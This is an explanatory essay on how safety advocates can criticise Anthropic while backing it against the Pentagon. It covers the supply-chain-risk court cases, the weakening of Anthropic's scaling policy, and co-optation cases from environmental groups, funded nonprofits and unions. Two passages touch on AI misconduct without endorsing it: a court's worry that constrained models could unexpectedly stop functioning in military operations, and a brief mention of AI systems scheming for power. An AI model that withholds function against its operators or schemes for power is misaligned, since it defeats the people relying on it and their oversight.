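# How safety advocates keep scrutinising an AI lab that is fighting a common adversary

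## The problem: a company can be right in one fight and wrong elsewhere

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude family of language models. It was founded by people who left OpenAI because they worried about the dangers of AI, and it has long presented itself as the developer that puts safety first. AI safety advocates are the researchers, writers and non-profit groups who press for stronger protection against harm from advanced AI. They have reason both to hope that a company that promises safety does well and to check whether it keeps its word, but in 2026 these two aims came into conflict.

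On Tuesday 24 February Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Anthropic until Friday afternoon to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The company had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human making the decision. The same day, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models. The new version dropped a commitment that required the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

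An advocate could easily think Anthropic was right in its dispute with the government and wrong to weaken its safety policy, but acting on both judgements is harder. The government was trying to do the company serious damage, so loud criticism in the same week could look like helping the government. Saying nothing, though, would mean accepting the weaker policy.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

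In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Talks about a wider deployment began that autumn. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them, and its military terms already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept two limits, one on surveillance and one on weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the surveillance limit by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law never addressed. The argument for the weapons limit was that Claude could not yet do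 the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not alter or shut down a model already running on military systems.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which treats a company as a danger to national security, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which treats it as essential to national security and compels it to supply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label and a ban on any commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. The formal notice reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose four-page memorandum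 justified the label, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its sensitive systems. Hegseth imposed it under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company filed both cases on 9 March, one before Lin in California and one before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that Lin ruled for the company in a preliminary decision on 26 March, but that in April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. MeriTalk reported that, for the time being, Anthropic could not take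 defence contracts but could work with other agencies, and contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

On 27 August Lin struck down the designation before her and the wider bans. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind the second designation covers the risk that any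 person may manipulate a product to deny its function, and that the majority required no bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress never meant the law for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Samuel Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

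The two courts disagree about what the fight is about, which affects what an advocate is supporting. If Lin is right, the government punished a company for its speech, and anyone who criticises officials has a stake in the result. (Groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Cato Institute filed amicus briefs, which are written arguments from non-parties, for Anthropic.) If the D.C. Circuit is right, Anthropic refused a term that its customer thought essential and lost the customer. Neither court examined whether Anthropic's own safety policy is any good. Even Lin, who gave the company nearly everything it asked for, accepted only that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

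### The commitment Anthropic gave up

Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could do catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. Each set had a number, its AI Safety Level. Anthropic spelled out levels 2 and 3 in detail, left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more, and switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

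Version 3 splits this scheme in two, according to Anthropic's announcement (2026). One part lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other is a more ambitious map from capabilities to safeguards, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments and on which it will grade its own progress. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a report on the risks its models pose, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. In February, Anthropic judged that its models did not yet require that review.

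Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first is that it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had reached a threshold, which makes rules tied to thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It backed a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. The second reason is that Anthropic had hoped reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but the US government turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. The third is that the safeguards for the higher levels may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest of its security standards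 "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined the upper levels loosely enough to pass them, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

According to a CNN report carried by CP24, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models. He said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

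Safety groups judged the change differently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes it as part of a race to the bottom. In that account, each company loosens its commitments because the others have not stopped, which speeds up development and gives the next company more reason to loosen its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research group GovAI, is milder. It holds that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments nobody will follow, and it welcomes the roadmap and the risk reports. It also warns that both rely largely on Anthropic's reporting about itself, and that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Someone who agrees with the Center for AI Safety will press Anthropic to restore the commitment, while someone who agrees with GovAI will want to read the risk reports closely to check whether they are candid. Either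 way, somebody outside the company has to keep looking, and the policy keeps changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

The timing suggested that Anthropic might have given way to the Pentagon. Gizmodo noted that the company told the Wall Street Journal the change had nothing to do with the negotiations. CNN's first report called the connection unclear, and a later version by Duffy and Eadicicco cited a source who said the two were unrelated. A denial is weak evidence by itself, but the content of the policy supports it. Hegseth wanted two restrictions removed from a contract, and neither was a promise about when to stop training, so changing the RSP gave him nothing he had asked for. Anthropic turned him down two days after the change. People inside the company had also been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, since before the Pentagon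 talks began.

On the other side, Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* points out that neither the announcement nor the Time interview mentions the Pentagon's pressure. But Anthropic does cite an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons, and the administration that was threatening the company is a large part of that climate. So there is good evidence that politics in general shaped the decision, but none that Anthropic offered the new policy as a concession. Advocates inclined to go easy on the company could have blamed the Pentagon if it had forced the change, but by Anthropic's own account, the company made the decision itself.

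### Backing and criticising at the same time

On 4 March, the day the formal notice arrived, Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, asked how people could back Anthropic on one narrow point while loudly criticising it on another. If the support is any broader, it becomes a general endorsement, and quiet criticism goes unheard while everyone is watching the larger fight.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (2026), written while the designation was still only a threat, makes one case for wanting the company to survive. Part of the case would apply to any firm. Alexander argues that the government would be turning a power meant for use against foreign spies into a way to destroy any domestic company whose contract terms it dislikes, and that every American company should object. The rest is specific to Anthropic, which Alexander considers the most safety-conscious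 AI company and expects to do much of the research on aligning AI (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) in the years before superintelligence. Alexander writes that surveillance and autonomous weapons were not "the hill I would have chosen to die on", but was encouraged that the company had an issue it would not give way on.

A footnote takes the argument further. Amodei and Anthropic had recently published work suggesting that they worried less than before about AI systems scheming for power, and more about people misusing AI. Alexander had wondered whether this was an honest opinion or an excuse to drop expensive safety work. The standoff suggested it was honest, because Anthropic was risking its income over misuse by humans, and an honest company might change its mind when the evidence changed. That inference is reasonable, but it can easily lead people to trust Anthropic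 too much on other subjects. Standing up to Hegseth is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but much weaker evidence about whether it will stop training a dangerous model when its competitors don't, a question Kaplan had answered that same week.

Others gave Anthropic less credit, even on the issue where it was resisting the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) quotes the director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 civil society groups, who called the company's limits "a bare minimum of responsible conduct". The coalition was already alarmed by Anthropic's part in military AI.

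The Center for AI Safety did what Tyre asked within one newsletter. It reported that Hegseth's wider ban exceeded the department's authority and then, under the next heading, attacked Anthropic for the commitment it had removed. Readers of a specialist newsletter can follow two arguments about one company, but in the wider debate people kept merging them. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replied that this reduces a question with many dimensions to whether people want more government or less. His example was that a person can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief demands bribes to let people through. Wiblin was defending Anthropic's supporters, but the same reasoning protects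 its critics, who can attack the new RSP and still oppose the Pentagon's designation.

### How an alliance weakens criticism

Other movements have faced this problem, and a few terms make their cases easier to compare. A corporate ally is a company that an advocacy group supports on at least one issue while still having reason to criticise it on others. The common adversary is the government, industry or movement that both oppose. Critical oversight means that an outside group investigates a company, publishes its findings and presses for change. Tyre's question is how to combine critical oversight with issue-limited support, which means publicly backing a company on one named issue while explicitly refusing to endorse the rest of its conduct. The risk is co-optation, in which a group's aims and statements gradually align with the interests of a company it works with. Because the change is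 gradual, it can happen without anyone deciding to soften their criticism.

Money is the most familiar route. A group that depends on a company's donations, or on donors whose wealth rises with its share price, has a reason to avoid findings that would hurt the company. Nobody needs to ask for silence. A director who hopes for a renewed grant can drop an idea for a report before anyone starts on it, leaving nothing for outsiders to notice. Anthropic, valued at $380 billion in February, has plenty to give. CP24 mentions its $20 million gift to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Part of the difficulty is that many safety advocates would welcome that gift because it funds things they want. The usual protection is a funding firewall, a rule or structure that keeps a company's money, or money that depends on its success, from influencing what a group says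 about it.

Critics also need things that only the company can provide, such as unpublished test results, early use of a model, or an hour with the people who wrote a policy, and the company can stop providing them. The same problem exists in version 3 of the RSP, under which Anthropic appoints the outside reviewers of its risk reports and gives them a text with few or no redactions. Anthropic promises to choose experts who have an incentive to be candid and no major conflicts of interest, but a reviewer who would like the job again still has to consider how the company will react to a harsh verdict. Without the access, though, reviewers would have much less to review. Some groups try to get access without becoming dependent on the company by using an adversarial review, in which the reviewers' task is to find what is wrong with a company's claims. Others avoid the need for access by publishing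 a scorecard, which rates several companies against criteria that the raters fix in advance.

A group that fears helping the adversary censors itself, even without any gift or favour from the company, because the adversary may use whatever it publishes. This worry was realistic in 2026. In the California case, the government relied on a leaked memo in which Amodei had attacked both the Pentagon and OpenAI, although Lin found no sign that officials knew of it when they made the designation. That memo came from the company itself, but a government whose case had come down to "trust" would surely have had some use for a respected safety group's report calling Anthropic untrustworthy.

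A funding firewall does not prevent this, because a group that takes no money from a company and never meets its staff can still delay publishing a criticism for fear of helping the company's adversary. That reason seems stronger as the adversary's attacks intensify, so oversight may be weakest when the company is under the most strain and has the most reason to cut corners. The fear can also be misplaced. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic restricted its models too much. A critic who said that the company had dropped a restriction it should have kept was arguing the opposite, and it is hard to see how the government's lawyers could have used that. How much a criticism helps the adversary depends on its content, which a group can check before deciding to keep quiet.

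### Why look at other movements

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is less than a year old and still in the courts, so we can't yet learn from it how such alliances end. Environmental groups, unions and rights groups have a much longer record. Some took corporate money, some made agreements with firms they had fought for years, and some later watched a government attack the companies they worked with. In those cases we can check whether the group kept criticising, whether the company changed, and whether a safeguard held when the company stood to lose by keeping it. The recent record offers some evidence too, since some safety advocates publicly broke with Anthropic later in 2026. Money, access and fear affect the people who run an organisation, and there is little reason to think that AI safety staff resist them better than anyone else.

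The comparison is weaker in other respects. An environmental group can often measure the harm it cares about, in tonnes of carbon dioxide or hectares of forest, and so can tell whether an ally is keeping its word. Catastrophic risk from AI cannot be measured that way, and Anthropic says it often cannot tell whether a model has passed a threshold. Research non-profits also lack the leverage that a union gets from members who can withhold their labour. According to Alexander, Anthropic will carry out much of the alignment research that advocates want done, so hurting the company could also hurt that research. An environmental group that campaigns against a supermarket or an oil firm seldom has that worry.

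The attack was also unusual. Wiblin notes that the government had previously used the designation only against foreign adversaries, and Alexander thought it could destroy the business. Advocates have a stronger reason to stay silent when they believe their ally may not survive the year than when it faces a bad quarter. Other movements mostly developed their safeguards under milder conditions.

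## What corporate money and partnership did to environmental and other nonprofits

Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organisation, took more than $26 million from people and subsidiaries linked to Chesapeake Energy, one of the biggest natural gas producers in the United States. The club was campaigning to close coal-fired power stations because they damage the climate, and Chesapeake sold the fuel most likely to replace coal. This made Chesapeake a corporate ally against a common adversary, the coal industry. Members, officials and reporters left a record of both the money and the positions the club took while receiving it.

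### The Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy

In the Sierra Club statement *Clean Energy*, Michael Brune, who became the club's executive director in March 2010, starts the story in 2005, when staff and volunteer leaders made climate change the club's highest priority. Its Beyond Coal campaign had already stopped several dozen new power stations. The board decided that natural gas, though "far from ideal", might be necessary on the way to clean energy. The first gifts from Chesapeake arrived in the same period, in 2007. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2012) reprinted part of the first news report, which put the gifts at over $25 million in total. Most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, and it helped pay for Beyond Coal.

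The club's 2006 energy policy had been more cautious about gas. It opposed new onshore gas and accepted only gas from existing fields as a transitional fuel. In autumn 2009, while the gifts were still coming in, the national club circulated a draft policy that departed from this. The draft alarmed the New York chapter because companies were preparing to drill there using hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which pumps water and chemicals into rock to release gas. The chapter feared that wells and pipelines would cover as much as a third of the state.

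According to a Dow Jones report in Financial Advisor, the Sierra Club's New York chapter wanted a statewide ban on most gas drilling while the club's executive director at the time, Carl Pope, was touring the country to promote gas, sometimes alongside McClendon. When chapters objected, Pope replied that the 20% of members who lived near drilling would surely be unhappy (Common Dreams, 2010). In the Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), the New York chapter recalls repeatedly hearing that the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel" and suspecting that something was wrong. Its members could not check because the club had kept the gifts anonymous, as TIME reported it did with many donations.

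Brune learned of the gifts soon after taking over. In August 2010 the board accepted his recommendation to stop taking money from the gas industry and all other fossil fuel companies and their executives. It rewrote the club's gift rules to match, and the club says it turned down another $30 million that donors had promised.

The club kept the past gifts secret for almost another 18 months. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don't Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012) describes how the secret came out. After a tip from an insider, the newsletter's reporter asked the club whether it took money from Chesapeake, and two of the club's activists in West Virginia asked Brune the same question. "We do not and will not take any money from Chesapeake", Brune replied. That was true at the time, but it left the activists with a false impression about the past. Within days,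 on 2 February 2012, Brune gave the story to TIME. According to a Politico report copied on the blog Eye on Miami (2012), many environmental activists were unhappy about the money, though some praised the club for admitting to it. In New York, many members who had suspected as much were relieved.

By then the club was arguing that the country should replace coal with renewable energy rather than gas wherever possible. It later started a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas. Marks (2012), in *McClendon*, reports that a critic at Chesapeake's annual meeting that June worried that the club would use the company's donations to attack the company. McClendon said that Chesapeake was done with the Sierra Club but that he did not regret working with it.

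The timing of the 2009 draft suggests that the money might have softened the club's position on gas. So does an assessment published by DeSmog, which pointed out that the club was working directly with Chesapeake and with a pro-gas foundation McClendon had set up, and that a hard line on fracking would endanger both relationships. But the club also had an honest reason to like gas. A profile of Pope in the trade magazine Oil and Gas Investor noted that, for air quality, gas ranked far ahead of coal and behind only renewables and efficiency. The board also came to favour gas at about the same time as the gifts began, so it is hard to say which led to the other.

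The club ended the alliance while $30 million was still on offer. Chapters that knew nothing of the gifts and saw the drilling at first hand pressed for the change, and a director who had not arranged the money made the decision. DeSmog similarly argued that many members opposed fracking and that the leaders of a democratic organisation had to take account of them. A research institute with a small staff and one large donor has no such membership to counter the donor's influence.

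### Did the donor change the group or choose it?

Chesapeake's money may have influenced what the club said about gas, or Chesapeake may have selected a group that already preferred gas to coal and helped it carry on. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to accept a gift. Refusing the money protects a group's judgement if influence explains some of what it says, but if selection explains all of it, the group will say the same things on a smaller budget.

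*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) followed the same pairs of companies and nonprofits over many years. This gives better evidence of how corporate money affects nonprofits than comparing those that take it with those that don't, which can't settle the question because the two groups probably differed before any money changed hands.

The researchers studied public comments on proposed federal regulations. Before a US agency adopts a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. Companies and nonprofits both comment. Officials may give extra weight to a nonprofit that agrees with a company, because they assume that it has no financial reason to. The researchers matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. The sample had 892 companies that had commented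 on at least one rule, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had both commented and received money from a corporate foundation.

The obvious objection to any such comparison is that similar organisations do similar things. A drug company's foundation tends to support health charities, and both the company and the charities comment on drug regulations, whether or not the grant has any effect. To deal with this, Bertrand and colleagues used what economists call firm–grantee fixed effects. In plain words, they compared each pair only with itself. If a company and a charity comment on the same rules every year, the method treats that as the pair's normal behaviour and sets it aside. What remains is whether the two overlap more than usual just after a grant. The equation is:

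overlap (company, nonprofit, year) = β × recent grant + the pair's usual level + the year's usual level + chance

"Overlap" is 1 if the company and the nonprofit both commented on the same rule that year and 0 otherwise. "Recent grant" is 1 if the company's foundation gave the nonprofit money in that year or the year before. The study aimed to estimate β, which measures how much more often a pair overlaps when there has been a recent grant.

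Most possible pairs have no connection, so the average chance of an overlap in any year was only 0.175%. A recent grant was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76% of that average. The increase was still 46% in a stricter test that also allowed for how active the company and the nonprofit each were that year in giving, receiving or commenting. In the same test, grants made the year after a comment had no link with overlap. That counts against the idea that companies were rewarding nonprofits for earlier comments, and it makes it less likely that the two had merely been growing closer for other reasons.

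The study by Bertrand and colleagues gives good evidence that grants affect whether a nonprofit comments on a donor's issue, but only a hint that they affect what it says. The researchers used software to compare the vocabulary of companies' and nonprofits' comments, giving extra weight to unusual words. After a recent grant, a pair's comments were more alike than was usual for that pair, but only by 6.1% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores normally vary). This small shift was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that large up to one time in ten. The researchers found no sign that nonprofits were using a donor's vocabulary to argue against it.

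Companies seem to have benefited. When a nonprofit with a recent grant commented alongside its donor, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was more similar to the donor's comment than to other companies' comments, by about 16% of a standard deviation. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, the donor also got about a third more mentions. Controlling for each company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results. However, the discussion explains the agency's decision and has no legal force. The legal text of a rule is too different in style to compare with a comment, so the study can show that these companies got more of the regulator's attention, but not that they got a different rule.

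### Bought comments or subsidised allies

Bertrand and colleagues see two possible explanations for their results. Nonprofits may change their comments in return for support, or companies may look for nonprofits that already agree with them about a particular rule and fund them to say so. In the second case, nobody changes their mind, and the grant only pays for staff time.

Telling these explanations apart would require comparing a nonprofit's comments on exactly the same question before and after a grant. Nonprofits don't usually comment twice on one rule, so the researchers instead compared comments sent to the same agency by companies in the same industry and nonprofits of the same type. Comments were still more alike after a grant, but by only 3.2% of a standard deviation, and the difference was again significant only at the 10% level. If subsidy were the whole explanation, companies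 would have to time their grants to moments when a particular nonprofit agreed with them more than usual, even within a narrow subject. Such precise timing is not far-fetched, since large companies employ people in Washington to follow agencies' plans day by day. The results suggest that companies bought some comments, but don't prove it.

Companies have bought nonprofits' support in individual cases. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but described the evidence as "unclear" after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million. In Cleveland, members of a Baptist church had marched against a power company's pricing plan, and their leader had expressed concerns about it. The company's foundation gave the church $100,000 in 2016, and that year the leader was the first to sign a letter supporting the plan. After an electricity company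 doubled its donations to the Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, the conference filed comments that repeated the company's lobbying material word for word. The conference's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the company's position. Companies can also withhold money from critics. When the NAACP's St. Louis branch asked Peabody Coal, a regular donor, about a missing grant, the company replied that it gave money only to its friends, and that the branch had spoken badly of coal to the government.

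These cases came to light because journalists, campaigners and lawyers went looking for abuses, so they are weak evidence of how common such deals are. But the amount companies give suggests that they take this giving seriously. Bertrand and colleagues estimate that the companies in their sample gave $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, or about 47% of what the companies spent lobbying the agencies concerned.

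Even if every grant went to a sincere ally, officials could still be misled. An official who receives a dozen letters supporting a company's position will reasonably take them as a dozen independent judgements. If the company paid for six of the writers to take part, and chose them because it knew what they would say, the letters are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers argue that disclosing the grants can reduce this problem. Similarly, if the Sierra Club's members had known in 2009 who was funding the club, they could have decided for themselves how far to trust Pope's enthusiasm for gas.

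The study has two gaps that matter for critical oversight. It leaves out direct gifts from companies and large personal gifts from their executives, because nobody can trace them reliably. Most of the money in the Sierra Club case came from McClendon, so the method would have missed it. The study also counts only the comments that nonprofits made, not those they decided against making. For a group that is supposed to criticise a company, silence is the greater worry. Save the Children, an international charity, had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several parts of the United States. It received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009 and dropped the campaign in 2010. Its leaders had decided that the tax was too controversial and not central to the charity's work, and they may have reached that view without either company saying anything to them.

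Nonprofits that focus on research or policy seemed less likely than others to comment because of a grant, which is mildly reassuring for research organisations. But the finding was only marginally significant, and it concerns speaking up for a donor, not whether a researcher will publish something that hurts one.

### Labels and shared directors

A company can draw a critic closer without giving it a grant. Loblaws, a Canadian grocery chain, asked Pollution Probe, an environmental group known as a technically competent watchdog, to endorse a line of green products in return for 1% of the sales and a dollar for every green T-shirt or sweatshirt. Once the arrangement began, Pollution Probe stopped challenging businesses in public. When Greenpeace then attacked the endorsement, Pollution Probe could say little in reply because it had no right under the agreement to test the products or publish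 any test results. Pollution Probe later adopted criteria for future endorsements.

A labelling deal may threaten a group's independence more than a donation does. A donation doesn't depend on the quality of the donor's products, but royalties rise with sales, so the group loses income if it reports a fault. It also embarrasses itself, because criticising the product means admitting that its endorsement was a mistake.

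Personal ties influence nonprofits more slowly. Swiss Interchurch Aid, a charity, appointed the general director of Nestlé to its board of trustees because it wanted financial expertise and better access to business. Activists objected that the charity could not campaign convincingly for affordable drinking water with a Nestlé executive on its board. Staff who planned to criticise Nestlé would now have to defend the plan to someone who worked there, even though the appointment did not oblige the charity to change its positions.

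None of these arrangements has to end in co-optation. The danger is greatest when a group has not thought about how it will handle disagreements with its partner and signs an agreement that does not protect its independence. Pollution Probe made both mistakes. Donors and charity-rating services can make such mistakes more likely because they often reward low overheads and quick, easily counted results. A corporate partnership can provide those, whereas a long investigation of a company may be expensive and produce nothing for years.

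### Partnership and the tone of criticism

If partnership weakens criticism, a group's public statements should become friendlier over time. Dzhengiz, Barkemeyer and Napolitano (2021) looked for this change in *Emotional framing of NGO press releases*, which covers 5,880 press releases that five international organisations issued between 2002 and 2017. Conservation International and WWF work closely with companies, while Friends of the Earth and Global Witness refuse to. Greenpeace mostly fights companies but sometimes cooperates with them through its own campaigns.

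The researchers chose 225 large companies, the 15 biggest in each of 15 industries, and found that only 1,109 releases, 19% of the total, named any of them. For each release, software subtracted the share of negative words from the share of positive words and compared the result with the same organisation's average. A score of zero means that a release was as positive as that organisation's average, and a score of 1 means that it was one standard deviation more positive.

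| Organisation | Partnerships with companies | Releases naming a company | Average tone of those releases | Change in tone, 2002–2005 to 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation International | Yes | 95 | +0.40 | Friendlier (t = 1.88, 10% level) |
| WWF | Yes | 111 | +0.18 | Friendlier (t = 3.07, 5% level) |
| Greenpeace | Some | 526 | −0.20 | Not significant |
| Global Witness | No | 177 | −0.19 | Not significant |
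| Friends of the Earth | No | 200 | −0.29 | Not significant |

The t values in the table measure how clearly a change stands out from ordinary variation between releases, not its size. Dzhengiz and colleagues also compared the first eight years with the last eight, and found that only Greenpeace changed significantly, becoming more hostile (t = 2.55, which they report at the 10% level). They conclude that the organisations are polarising, with those that accept partnerships growing warmer towards business and those that refuse growing colder. The evidence that the first group grew warmer comes from about 200 press releases over 16 years. The evidence that the second grew colder is weaker still, because neither of the organisations that refuse partnerships changed significantly, and Greenpeace, which did become more hostile, sometimes cooperates with companies.

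The results can't show that partnership caused the friendlier tone. WWF and Conservation International were already open to working with companies in 2002, so there is no earlier period to compare with. Unlike Bertrand and colleagues, who matched comments to grants, the researchers didn't match changes in tone to the dates of particular agreements. They also chose the five organisations for their differing attitudes to business, which builds selection into the comparison.

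Friendlier language can also have more ordinary explanations. Of Global Witness's 177 releases that named a company, 145 were about banks or oil and gas companies, while electronics companies drew kinder language than average across the sample. An organisation that starts writing about computer makers instead of oil companies will therefore sound friendlier even if its opinion of either hasn't changed. A company may also have earned the praise by cutting its pollution, and software that counts positive words cannot distinguish deserved praise from flattery. Announcing a new partnership also raises the score, because such announcements use positive language.

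Still, selection and influence may both play a part. Dzhengiz and colleagues note that good experiences with one partnership can make an organisation keener on the next. Conservation International went back to Starbucks, Disney and HP, and WWF to Coca-Cola. A group with a mild preference for cooperation could sign one agreement, come to like the people it works with, and sign another. Influence would then explain more and more of what came later, even if selection explained the first agreement.

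### What partners gained, and whether they kept criticising

There is a serious case for partnership. Outsiders have no say in many company decisions, and a group without a union's leverage may need another way to influence them. WWF helped the clothing company H&M draft its water policy, and the Environmental Defense Fund sought similar influence through its work with McDonald's. Corporate donations can also strengthen a campaign. The Sierra Club says that Beyond Coal, working with hundreds of other organisations, stopped more than 160 new coal plants and kept 500 million tons of carbon out of the atmosphere. Nobody can say how much of that work Chesapeake's gifts paid for. But if the club had refused the money in 2007, it would have had $26 million less to spend over the next three years, and the opposition to coal would have been weaker.

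Some companies also value critics who keep their distance. An adviser at Shell once explained that the oil company did not want to get "too pally" with Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, because closeness would destroy the value of Amnesty's opinion. A company that thinks this way has its own reason to protect a partner's independence, unlike one that mainly wants good publicity.

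The evidence that nonprofits keep criticising the companies they partner with is thin, and the best of it concerns Greenpeace. According to Dzhengiz and colleagues, Greenpeace worked with companies mostly by getting them to sign up to its own campaigns, such as one to remove toxic chemicals from clothing. After Adidas joined that campaign, Greenpeace kept criticising the company for not explaining how it would keep its promise. Greenpeace announced a victory only after Adidas produced a credible plan. Greenpeace could say that Adidas was falling short without embarrassing itself because it had set the terms and had not tied its reputation to the company's success.

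Conservation International found this harder. In 2001 it began working with the oil company BP on ways to reduce the environmental damage BP caused, and the two helped write industry guidelines. After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and caused an enormous oil spill, the organisation's chairperson acknowledged that this work had clearly not been enough. This was candid, but by then many others were criticising BP too.

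When a nonprofit goes quiet about a corporate partner, other groups can still criticise the company. Greenpeace attacked McDonald's, a partner of Conservation International, for buying soya from the Amazon, and Global Witness attacked HSBC, a partner of WWF, over alleged tax evasion and money laundering. A movement can therefore keep scrutinising a company while some of its members work with it, as long as others stay independent. But Dzhengiz and colleagues warn that groups which refuse partnerships lose funding and access to executives, and may lose their place in the voluntary bodies where companies and campaigners write standards together. If enough of these groups are shut out, the companies will be judged mostly by their own partners.

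## What happened when unions allied with employers

The leaders of two large American unions went quiet about dangers that their own members saw or faced at work. One union had signed a contract with nursing home owners, and the leaders of the other had grown loyal to the coal industry. In both unions, members eventually rebelled. This happened even though a union ought to find it easier than an environmental charity does to work with a company and still criticise it. Union members are inside the company every day, so they don't need a manager's permission to find out what is wrong, and if their leaders keep quiet, they can vote them out or stop work.

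### The nursing home agreement

In 2003 the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents health workers among others, made a secret agreement with a group of California nursing home chains. Their common adversary was the state legislature, at least on the budget. Both thought that Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid nursing homes too little. The owners also wanted protection from families' lawsuits over neglect.

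*Union Disunity* (Matt Smith, 2007), an article in the newspaper SF Weekly that is fiercely critical of the union, describes the terms from two leaked copies. SEIU promised to use its influence with Democratic legislators to pass a bill raising Medi-Cal payments, which patient advocates valued at more than $2 billion over four years, and to lobby for limits on patients' right to sue. It also promised to oppose any law or regulation on staffing or funding in long-term care that did not meet "mutually agreed objectives", which in effect let the owners veto the union's position on how many carers a home should have.

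In return, the owners would stop resisting the union in a certain number of homes if the funding bill passed, and in more if the limits on lawsuits passed too. Nursing home companies normally fight organising drives, sometimes by intimidating or firing workers who support the union. The legislature passed the funding bill, known as AB 1629, in 2004.

Workers who joined the union through the deal got a "template" contract that the union and the owners had written in advance. Its gag clause barred the union from reporting health care violations to regulators, other officials or journalists unless the law required a report, as it did for egregious abuse and neglect. Workers could not picket, and managers kept control of pay and benefits. *Service Employees End California Nursing Home Partnership*, an article in the union activist magazine Labor Notes, reports that workers also had no right to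 strike and that the union could not campaign aggressively in public for more staff per patient.

The exception for legally required reports did not cover the problem that workers most wanted to raise. When United Healthcare Workers-West (UHW), SEIU's branch for health workers in California, surveyed 1,600 members under these contracts, their main complaint was that short staffing stopped them from caring for patients properly. SEIU did not drop the subject entirely. The agenda of a California State Senate (2005) hearing lists an SEIU representative speaking on wages and staffing, along with a lobbyist for the nursing home industry. But SEIU had given up the right to campaign on staffing against the owners' wishes.

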